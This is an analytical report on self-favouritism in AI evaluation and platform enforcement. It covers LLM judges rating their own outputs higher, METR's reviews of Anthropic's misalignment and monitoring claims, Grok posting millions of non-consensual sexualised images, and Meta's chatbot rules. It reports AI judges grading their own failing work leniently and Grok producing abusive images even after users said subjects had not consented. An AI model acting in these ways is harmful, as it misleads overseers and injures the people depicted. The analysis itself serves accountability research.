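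The bias was only about 0.02 on a scale where most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1. But that was about the same as the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it could change which of them came first. The study excluded potentially harmful requests, so its results apply more to helpfulness and accuracy than to safety.

Another possible explanation is that the question is too hard for the judge. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On one set of general knowledge questions, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer over a better one with an average probability of 62%. For other models' wrong answers, the probability was about 43%, so only 19 of the 62 points were self-preference.

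Across 37,448 comparisons, this control explained about 90% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. About half of the results remained statistically significant, and larger models tended to show more of the remaining bias. Most of the judges were models from 2024 or earlier, so the 90% figure may not hold for current models.

Strict marking criteria do not stop models from favouring their own output. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) describes a test in which AI judges answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a piece of code passed a given test. The researchers could check the answers by running the code. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time, but it was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models.

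That ratio is so high partly because GPT-5 rarely passed other models' failing code. GPT-5 may also have missed faults in its own code for the same reason it made them, without favouritism. The reason matters little to a company that uses its own model as a grader, since the model would overlook its own failures either way.

Pombal and colleagues also tested AI judges on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. Self-preference changed models' scores by up to 10 points out of 100, and GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points compared with a panel of judges. Judges were more biased on criteria about when to send someone to emergency care than on criteria about accuracy. Llama 4 Maverick, however, was harsher on its own answers than on those of unrelated models. On a separate set of instruction-following tasks, a majority vote among judges from five model families reduced the bias but did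 not eliminate it.

#### Familiar text

AI judges may favour a model because its writing resembles their own. In Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), *Who Judges Matters*, downloadable (open-weight) models from four families judged pairs of answers to 194 prompts. No model judged its own answers, but a family's answers still received 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from the other judges. The gap did not shrink when the researchers adjusted for human ratings of a sample of answers.

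Answers from a judge's own family were easier for it to predict, and adjusting for this reduced the same-family effect by 61%. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others was misleading. It made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi look neutral because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. When the researchers instead compared how different judges rated the same family, both had a bias of 7.6 points.

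Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from a test of self-preference. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, then judged their own and one another's choices. Some gave their own choices higher scores, but self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of the choices and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. This fits the idea that much of the bias comes from familiar wording.

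Self-preference returned when the sets were labelled. A judge scored a set about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale when told it was "your own selection" than when told the same set came from another model. The effect was similar whether or not the label was true. A company that uses an LLM judge should therefore hide who wrote each answer, though this does not solve everything.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found that eight more recent models favoured their own answers even when the models' names were hidden. Each model answered 620 questions from practising doctors and then ranked all eight answers to each question. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models did. The difference was 2.94 places for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.97 for Claude Opus 5. Revealing the names reduced the average bias by only 0.09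 places.

These large figures measure disagreement with other models, not with doctors, whose review was still incomplete. GPT-5.6 Sol could have judged some of its own answers correctly where the other judges were wrong. The result also depends on the measure used. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, but gave them lower scores. A company that wanted to look impartial could report only the scores.

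#### Grading safety

The evidence on safety grading is more mixed. *aipsy-judge* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to grade 3,000 chatbot messages on mental health, companionship and coaching. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave Gemini's messages an average of 4.14 out of 5, while the other two judges gave them 3.16.

Most of that gap was probably general leniency. Judging by the published averages, Gemini also scored the other companies' messages about 0.6 points higher than the other two judges did, which leaves roughly 0.4 points of extra leniency toward its own company's messages. That may be an overestimate, because scores were capped at 5, which left Gemini less room to raise the scores of better messages. The GPT and Claude judges scored their own companies' messages about 0.12 points lower than the other judges did.

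Gemini also flagged 9.7% of replies to people in crisis as failures, while Claude flagged 30.8%. A host that used such a lenient grader for every model would test all of them badly, even if it had no bias towards its own. One psychologist provided the human ratings. Keeman and Keeman's company released its own grader with the study, so it had a reason to find fault with the alternatives.

Two other safety tests found no clear self-preference. *CAREBench* (2026), which tests risks to children, ranked the models in much the same order whichever company's model did the grading. *MHSafeEval* (2026), a mental health test, compared harm labels from an OpenAI judge and a Google judge. The two judges agreed on about 60% of the replies from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 62% of those from Google's Gemini 2.5. This is weaker evidence, because an agreement rate does not show which judge was more lenient, and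 judges that disagree on about four replies in ten are a poor check on each other.

### The grader in Azure's own tools

Microsoft also sells Azure tools that let customers test their own applications. In April 2026, it named OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model that writes the attacks and grades the answers for harm. By June, it described the graders only as its "hosted safety models". Microsoft may still use GPT-4o for grading, or it may have replaced it.

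These tools are separate from the safety leaderboard, where Microsoft uses the graders that come with HarmBench. But a customer choosing between MAI and Grok may well run both through Azure's tools. If GPT-4o does the grading and its scores are biased towards OpenAI's models, both MAI and Grok would look worse by comparison. A grader built on an MAI model would create a more direct conflict of interest.

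Microsoft checked its grader against people, who labelled 500 texts for each type of harm on the same scale of 0 to 7. Microsoft reports close agreement on sexual content and self-harm, and less on violence and hate. It gives no figures and does not break down the results by which model wrote the text, so the check cannot reveal self-preference.

The loosest version of the check also counted scores up to two levels apart as a match. By default, Azure's tools pass any answer that scores 3 or below. If a person scores an answer 5 and the grader scores it 3, that version counts a match even though the grader passed an answer the person would have failed. Microsoft could settle the question of bias by having people regrade a few hundred answers from each model, without knowing which model wrote them, and publishing how many failures the grader missed for each model.

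### Which comparisons companies publish

Suppose a company compares its model with an equally safe rival on five independent tests, each as likely to favour one as the other. The company's model has a 97% chance of winning at least one (1 − 0.5⁵). If the company publishes only the tests its model wins, readers will get the wrong impression even though every number is true. They could detect the omissions only if the company had announced its list of tests in advance.

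When Microsoft launched MAI-Thinking-1 in June 2026, it reported that people preferred the model to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a blind comparison. Microsoft had commissioned the comparison from a company called Surge, according to Tech Times' *Microsoft Built Its Own AI To Depend On OpenAI And Anthropic Less* (2026). Microsoft also said its model matched the larger Claude Opus 4.6 on coding tests. Tech Times mentions no blind comparison with Opus.

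Hiding the models' names prevents raters from favouring a brand, but the client can still choose the questions or the competing model. Surge was in a similar position to the Gujarat auditors whom factories hired directly, although there is no sign that it changed any results. The comparison also measured which answers people liked, which may include answers that a safety reviewer would reject.

Some companies have published results in which their own models scored lower than others. Amazon, for example, reported that its model Ergo scored below Claude and GPT-6 Astra on Amazon's coding test. Losing to Claude hurt Amazon less than it seems to, because Amazon also profits from Claude's sales.

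In November 2025, Anthropic published a test of whether models respond equally well to matching requests from opposite political sides. The main grader was one of Anthropic's own models, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, and GPT-5 scored 89%. The grader therefore ranked two competitors above both Claude models, although it could still have scored its own answers too high. Anthropic partly addressed this by repeating some of the grading with GPT-5.

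In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Claude overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude was good at following the right instructions when instructions conflicted, but was easier to jailbreak than o3.

Both companies published results that helped a competitor, which counts against the idea that developers always bias their tests in their own favor. Each also knew that the other was about to publish a report on its models, which may have discouraged fair criticism as well as unfair criticism. Testing is not mutual when a host evaluates the models in its own catalogue. Microsoft tests Grok, but xAI does not publish an official safety ranking of MAI on Azure.

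In a May post, Microsoft (2026) repeated the warning from Grok 4.3's model card and told developers to treat it as "a deployment checklist item, not a footnote". The warning is useful to customers, but the post would also have been a good place to publish comparable figures for MAI.

### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic regularly publishes reports on whether its models could cause a catastrophe, and it has let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, review some of these reports. Readers can use the reviews to compare a company's judgement of its own models with an outsider's. The reviews do not show how a company treats rivals, because Anthropic assessed only its own models.

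In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report that covered the risk that its models could automate AI research. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It also published an updated review that anticipated changes to the public report, so the process allowed Anthropic to correct its work.

In its August report, Anthropic raised its risk estimate for misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, from very low to low. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October, agreed that the risk was probably low. Unlike Anthropic, METR based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training.

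If models' limited abilities are the main protection, the risk could rise quickly as they become more capable, even if Anthropic's safeguards stay the same. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples Anthropic had left out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

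In November, METR published the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using the company's internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review that month, METR found that Anthropic's August report had understated this acceleration.

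METR broadly confirmed one of Anthropic's conclusions but found that the company had been too optimistic about some of the evidence. This looks like leniency towards its own models, but it could also be an honest error in a fast-changing field. Anthropic gave METR the data that exposed the problem, which a company determined to hide it would probably not have done.

The public still cannot check much of METR's work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the acceleration, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, and a company would also want to keep such information from its competitors. METR saw the evidence before the redactions, so its judgement is worth more than one based only on the public report.

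METR also depends on the developer for access. After an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it acknowledged that its methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review. An outside reviewer of Azure's safety tests would face the same difficulty, and would need access to Microsoft's unpublished results for rival models as well as MAI.

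## Enforcement against a platform's own chatbot on X and WhatsApp

Around the start of 2026, users of X found they could ask Grok to undress people in photographs. Grok edited the pictures and posted the results publicly from its own account. X prohibits sharing sexual images without the subject's consent, so it had to decide how to apply that rule to its own company's chatbot.

The record on X and Meta, like the competition cases, is a poor guide to how often platforms treat their own AI leniently, because when a platform quietly restricts its chatbot before anyone complains, there is no news coverage to study.

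### The scale of Grok's images

The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41% of Grok's image posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The newspaper used AI models to sort 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January, then checked some by hand, according to *Musk's AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, randomly sampled 20,000 Grok images from 29 December to 8 January and classed 65% as sexualised. That implies about 3 million sexualised images among all those Grok made in that period, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate for children is based on 101 images in the sample, so with sampling error alone the true number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000.

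The CCDH did not look at users' prompts, so its total includes both altered photographs of real people and pictures of invented ones, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* pointed out. A rule about consent covers only real people, so fewer than 3 million images broke it, but the sample can't show how many.

### Whether the images broke X's rule

X has published several versions of its rule on non-consensual nudity. *Non-consensual nudity policy* (2021) sets the strictest penalty. *Private Content* (2024), which was still on X's website in June 2026, lists milder ones. X rewrote the rule after the Grok images, in *Non-consensual nudity policy* (2026).

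| Date of the text | Altered images it covers | Penalty for the account that first posts one |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | A real person's face on a nude body | Immediate and permanent suspension |
| March 2024 | A real person's face on a nude body | Removal of the post and a temporary posting ban; suspension for repeat offenders or accounts that post nothing else |
| August 2026 | Any AI image that sexualises an identifiable adult without consent | Possible suspension |

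The milder penalties appeared almost two years before the Grok images, so X did not introduce them to protect Grok from this scandal. In April 2024 both older texts were online, and it isn't clear which penalty a moderator would have applied.

Many of the Grok images showed people in bikinis, not nude. Under the older texts, a moderator could have argued either way about whether they were banned. X didn't resolve this until August 2026, when it extended the rule to sexually suggestive edits. It also banned users from asking an AI tool for such images, even if the attempt fails.

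X set no penalty for Grok, though it is reasonable to blame the user, who chose the victim. When someone uploads an image made elsewhere, X can suspend the account that published it. In this case, Grok's account published the images, and X left it online.

### How X responded

At the start of January, X began by warning users through its safety account that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it (Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). On 9 January, xAI limited image editing to paying users. This reduced the number of people who could misuse the feature, but paying customers still could.

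Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Two days later, X said it had stopped Grok from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The block covered all users, but only in places where such images are illegal, according to Crowell & Moring's *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools*. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still online.

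X took at least 16 days to block the edits, counting from the start of the CCDH's sample. By the CCDH's estimate, Grok was posting about 270,000 sexualised images a day.

The block was also incomplete. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people after users said the subjects had not consented (The News International, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, 2026). Reuters reported that ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same kind of request. The fault was therefore specific to Grok, so we cannot compare its treatment with that of a rival chatbot with the same fault.

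Understaffing may explain part of the delay. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites reporting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of monthly users. Vergnolle argues that the company removed guardrails, or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value.

### How X treats ordinary accounts

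X was also slow to act against ordinary accounts. For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), researchers posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X, then reported half as non-consensual nudity and half as copyright violations. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours, but none of the other 25 in more than three weeks.

The sample is small, but zero removals out of 25 would have been unlikely if X had been removing even one in nine images reported for nudity. So X was barely enforcing its nudity rule against anyone when images were reported this way, which makes its slowness over Grok look less like leniency towards its own chatbot. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, similarly describes non-consensual AI images on X as a problem that goes well beyond Grok, and says X blocked the campaign group AlgorithmWatch from researching it.

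The copyright result shows that X could act quickly when it had a legal incentive. Under US law, a platform that ignores a valid copyright notice risks losing its protection from liability. Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has also required platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. The same audit might therefore produce a very different result today.

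Researchers could extend the audit to test for favouritism. They would have Grok post a set of sexualised images of invented people, use ordinary accounts to post a similar set made with another tool, and report both sets on the same day. If X removed the second set sooner, it would be hard to attribute the difference to weak policing alone.

### Regulators and a Dutch court

Eleven months after the images appeared, no regulator had published a final decision on them. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open after its October update. Ofcom had narrowed the case to illegal content and had made no findings. It would have to publish provisional findings and hear X's response before it could impose a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue.

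Data protection authorities in the UK (ICO, 2026) and Ireland (Data Protection Commission, 2026) opened their own investigations in February. The European Commission was examining Grok under the Digital Services Act, and Vergnolle described that case as undecided on 3 December.

The division between X and xAI has complicated the UK case. In February, Ofcom decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Ofcom could still investigate Grok's output on X, and it audited X and Grok from its own accounts and devices in February and March.

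The best evidence of special treatment comes from X's own risk reports. The Digital Services Act requires X to assess the risks its service creates. Vergnolle found that X had filed three annual reports without assessing Grok, and had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle argues that the law requires an assessment of each version of Grok because each is either part of X or closely enough related to it, though X may regard Grok as another company's product. If Vergnolle is right, X exempted its own chatbot from a check that covers the rest of the platform.

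A court acted sooner than the regulators. Offlimits, a Dutch centre on online sexual abuse, sued alongside a victim support fund because it thought the regulators were too slow (Jahangir, 2026, *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*). PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non-consensual nude images* reports that Offlimits told the court Grok had made a video without checking whether the person in it consented, and that the companies did not contradict this.

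On 26 March, the Amsterdam court banned X and xAI from making or distributing such images of Dutch residents. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the court also barred X from offering Grok on its platform as long as people could still use it to make illegal images. The penalty is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million.

The court and the regulators are all asking whether X met a fixed legal standard, not whether it treated Grok better than anyone else.

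### Apple and Google as a check on ownership

Apple and Google distribute both X and Grok through their app stores but own neither. Google even sells a competing chatbot, Gemini. If ownership were the main reason for X's leniency, we would expect the stores to have been stricter than X.

In January, three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. They contrasted the companies' inaction with how quickly they had removed apps for reporting immigration enforcement (Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*). Neither company publicly removed Grok, but Apple pressed xAI in private. In a letter to the senators dated 30 January, Apple said it had found both apps in breach of its rules and demanded a plan to fix them. It rejected a first update as inadequate, then accepted X's changes but rejected Grok's again and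 warned that it might remove the app. It eventually approved another version of Grok. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* describes the letter, which NBC News obtained.

Apple was therefore stricter than its store listings suggest, and its threat may have caused some of the changes X and xAI announced in January. But NBC found that users could still get around some of the restrictions by rewording their requests. According to *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026), both stores still carried Grok in December.

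The stores removed many smaller apps that did the same thing. In January, the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog, found 55 "nudify" apps on Google's store and 47 on Apple's (Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report*, 2026). Apple then removed 24 apps and Google suspended several (Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI 'nudify' apps*). In November, Apple removed 19 more after an outside investigation found abusive tools hidden behind ordinary features (AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network*, 2026).

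The contrast suggests that size protects an app from removal. Apple negotiated with xAI for weeks, and removing Grok would have meant a public fight with Elon Musk, whose companies were already suing Apple. The maker of a small face-swapping app couldn't put similar pressure on Apple. Microsoft, which doesn't own Grok either, also chose to work with xAI and keep selling the model.

However, a store could reasonably remove an app built to undress people but ask for fixes to Grok. The app would have little use without that function, while Grok does many other things.

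The stores were not strict with small apps either. Apple removed 24 apps after the watchdog's search, about half the number the watchdog had found in its store. Researchers from Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps and found that 109 could make non-consensual nudes, according to Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores*. In October, test accounts for a 13-year-old boy still had access to 135 nudify apps (Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids*, 2026).

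Those 135 apps had earned $3.9 billion, and the stores take a share of such revenue. That commission may explain some of the leniency, though the $3.9 billion probably includes spending on harmless features.

The watchdog's lists could help separate the effect of an app's size from that of its purpose. For each app, a researcher could record the number of downloads, whether it advertised undressing, and how long the store took to remove it after the report. If popular apps stayed up longer than obscure ones with the same function, bargaining power or commission would be the more likely reason.

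The app stores' response weakens the case that X spared Grok because X owned it, because companies with no stake in Grok also kept it available while they demanded changes. But X had more control than Apple. X could have switched off Grok's image editing on the first day, whereas Apple could only reject updates or remove the whole app.

### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

On WhatsApp, Meta adopted a rule that shut out its rivals' chatbots and left its own in place. OpenAI and Microsoft had offered ChatGPT and Copilot inside the app through a paid service that companies use to exchange messages with customers. In October 2025, Meta changed the terms to ban AI providers from the service if a chatbot was the main thing they offered. A bank, for example, could still use AI to answer customers' questions. Meta kept the right to decide which companies the ban covered.

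The ban took effect for existing chatbots on 15 January 2026, and ChatGPT and Copilot left WhatsApp. Meta AI stayed because it is part of the app and does not need the business service.

Meta said that the chatbots strained systems it had not designed for them. That may be true, since people can exchange dozens of messages with a chatbot in one sitting. But Motta listed insufficient capacity among the excuses that utilities have used to turn away competitors, and Meta's rule fits its explanation poorly. A limit on messages would have dealt with the strain directly. Meta instead banned even a small general-purpose chatbot while allowing a bank's assistant that might send far more messages.

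In March 2026, Meta offered to let rival chatbots back onto WhatsApp in Europe for a fee. This also weakened its argument, because if a fee could make the extra traffic acceptable, Meta could have charged one from the start.

Competition authorities acted faster on WhatsApp than regulators did on Grok. Italy's authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms in December 2025, before the ban applied to existing chatbots. The European Commission opened a case that month and issued an interim order in June 2026, about five months after ChatGPT left WhatsApp. Such an order requires only initial evidence of a breach and an urgent risk of serious harm to competition, so it does not settle whether Meta broke the law.

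The WhatsApp rule governs which chatbots can operate on the platform, and Meta did not justify it as a way to protect users from harmful answers. It is evidence that Meta favors its own chatbot, not that Meta polices that chatbot's safety more leniently. But the rule makes leniency harder to detect, because once rivals are gone, nobody can check whether Meta would have punished ChatGPT for something it tolerated from Meta AI.

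### Meta's chatbot rules and the nudify advertisers

In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal standards allowed its chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children. Staff from Meta's legal, policy and engineering teams had approved the standards. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine but said the passages were mistaken and contradicted its policies. It removed them after Reuters asked about them.

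Careless moderation explains this less easily than it explains X's failure to act on reports, because Meta's staff had written and approved the permission. Meta later told its chatbots to avoid such conversations with teenagers, and in January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters.

Later that August, Reuters reported that Meta's platforms carried flirtatious chatbots posing as Taylor Swift and other celebrities without their permission. Users had made many of them with Meta's tools, but a Meta employee had made at least three. When asked for intimate pictures, some of the bots produced realistic images of the celebrities in lingerie or in the bath. Meta said its tools should not have made those images and blamed weak enforcement of its own rules. It deleted about a dozen of the bots shortly before Reuters published the story.

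Meta's treatment of nudify advertisers is the nearest comparison, since the advertised apps also make sexual images of real people. In June 2025, Meta removed many of the hundreds of nudify adverts that CBS News had found on its platforms. It also filed a lawsuit in Hong Kong against the company behind the nudify app CrushAI, saying the company had repeatedly evaded its advertising checks.

Meta sued the outside company but corrected its own product. This difference is weaker evidence of leniency than it seems, because Meta can't sue itself and can change its own chatbot at any time. In both cases, Meta took its most visible steps after journalists had found the problem.

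Meta also appears to police paying advertisers weakly when its own AI is not involved. In December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam adverts, which had appeared billions of times in the EU (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta can still contest this finding. If the Commission is right, Meta tolerated harmful conduct by outside companies that paid it, which suggests that revenue is a cause of leniency.

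An investigator with access to Meta's files could make a fairer comparison by measuring the time from the first internal warning to removal, for both the celebrity bots and a sample of nudify adverts. The public record starts only when a journalist contacts Meta, so it omits the earlier period, when Meta would have had the most freedom to favour itself.

### Labels on AI images

Labels should be easier to study than suspensions, because anyone can post an image and see whether the platform marks it as AI-made. But Meta can add a hidden marker to every picture its generator produces and look for that marker when someone posts the picture on Instagram. For other companies' images, it relies on those companies to add markers it can read. An even-handed platform would therefore probably label its own images more reliably than those from other companies.

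In 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, put 516 AI-generated posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled only about 30% of them. That rate combines results across platforms and AI tools, so it does not show whether platforms are more lenient towards content made with their own tools.

A tester could check for favouritism by posting equal numbers of similar images from Meta's generator and a rival's on new Instagram accounts. About 160 images from each would usually be enough to distinguish a labelling rate of 30% from one of 45%. The tester should then repeat the test with screenshots, which usually lose the hidden markers. If Meta labelled its own images more often only while the markers were intact, its better information about those images would explain the gap. If it labelled them less often even with the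 markers intact, it would be ignoring information it had about its own product.
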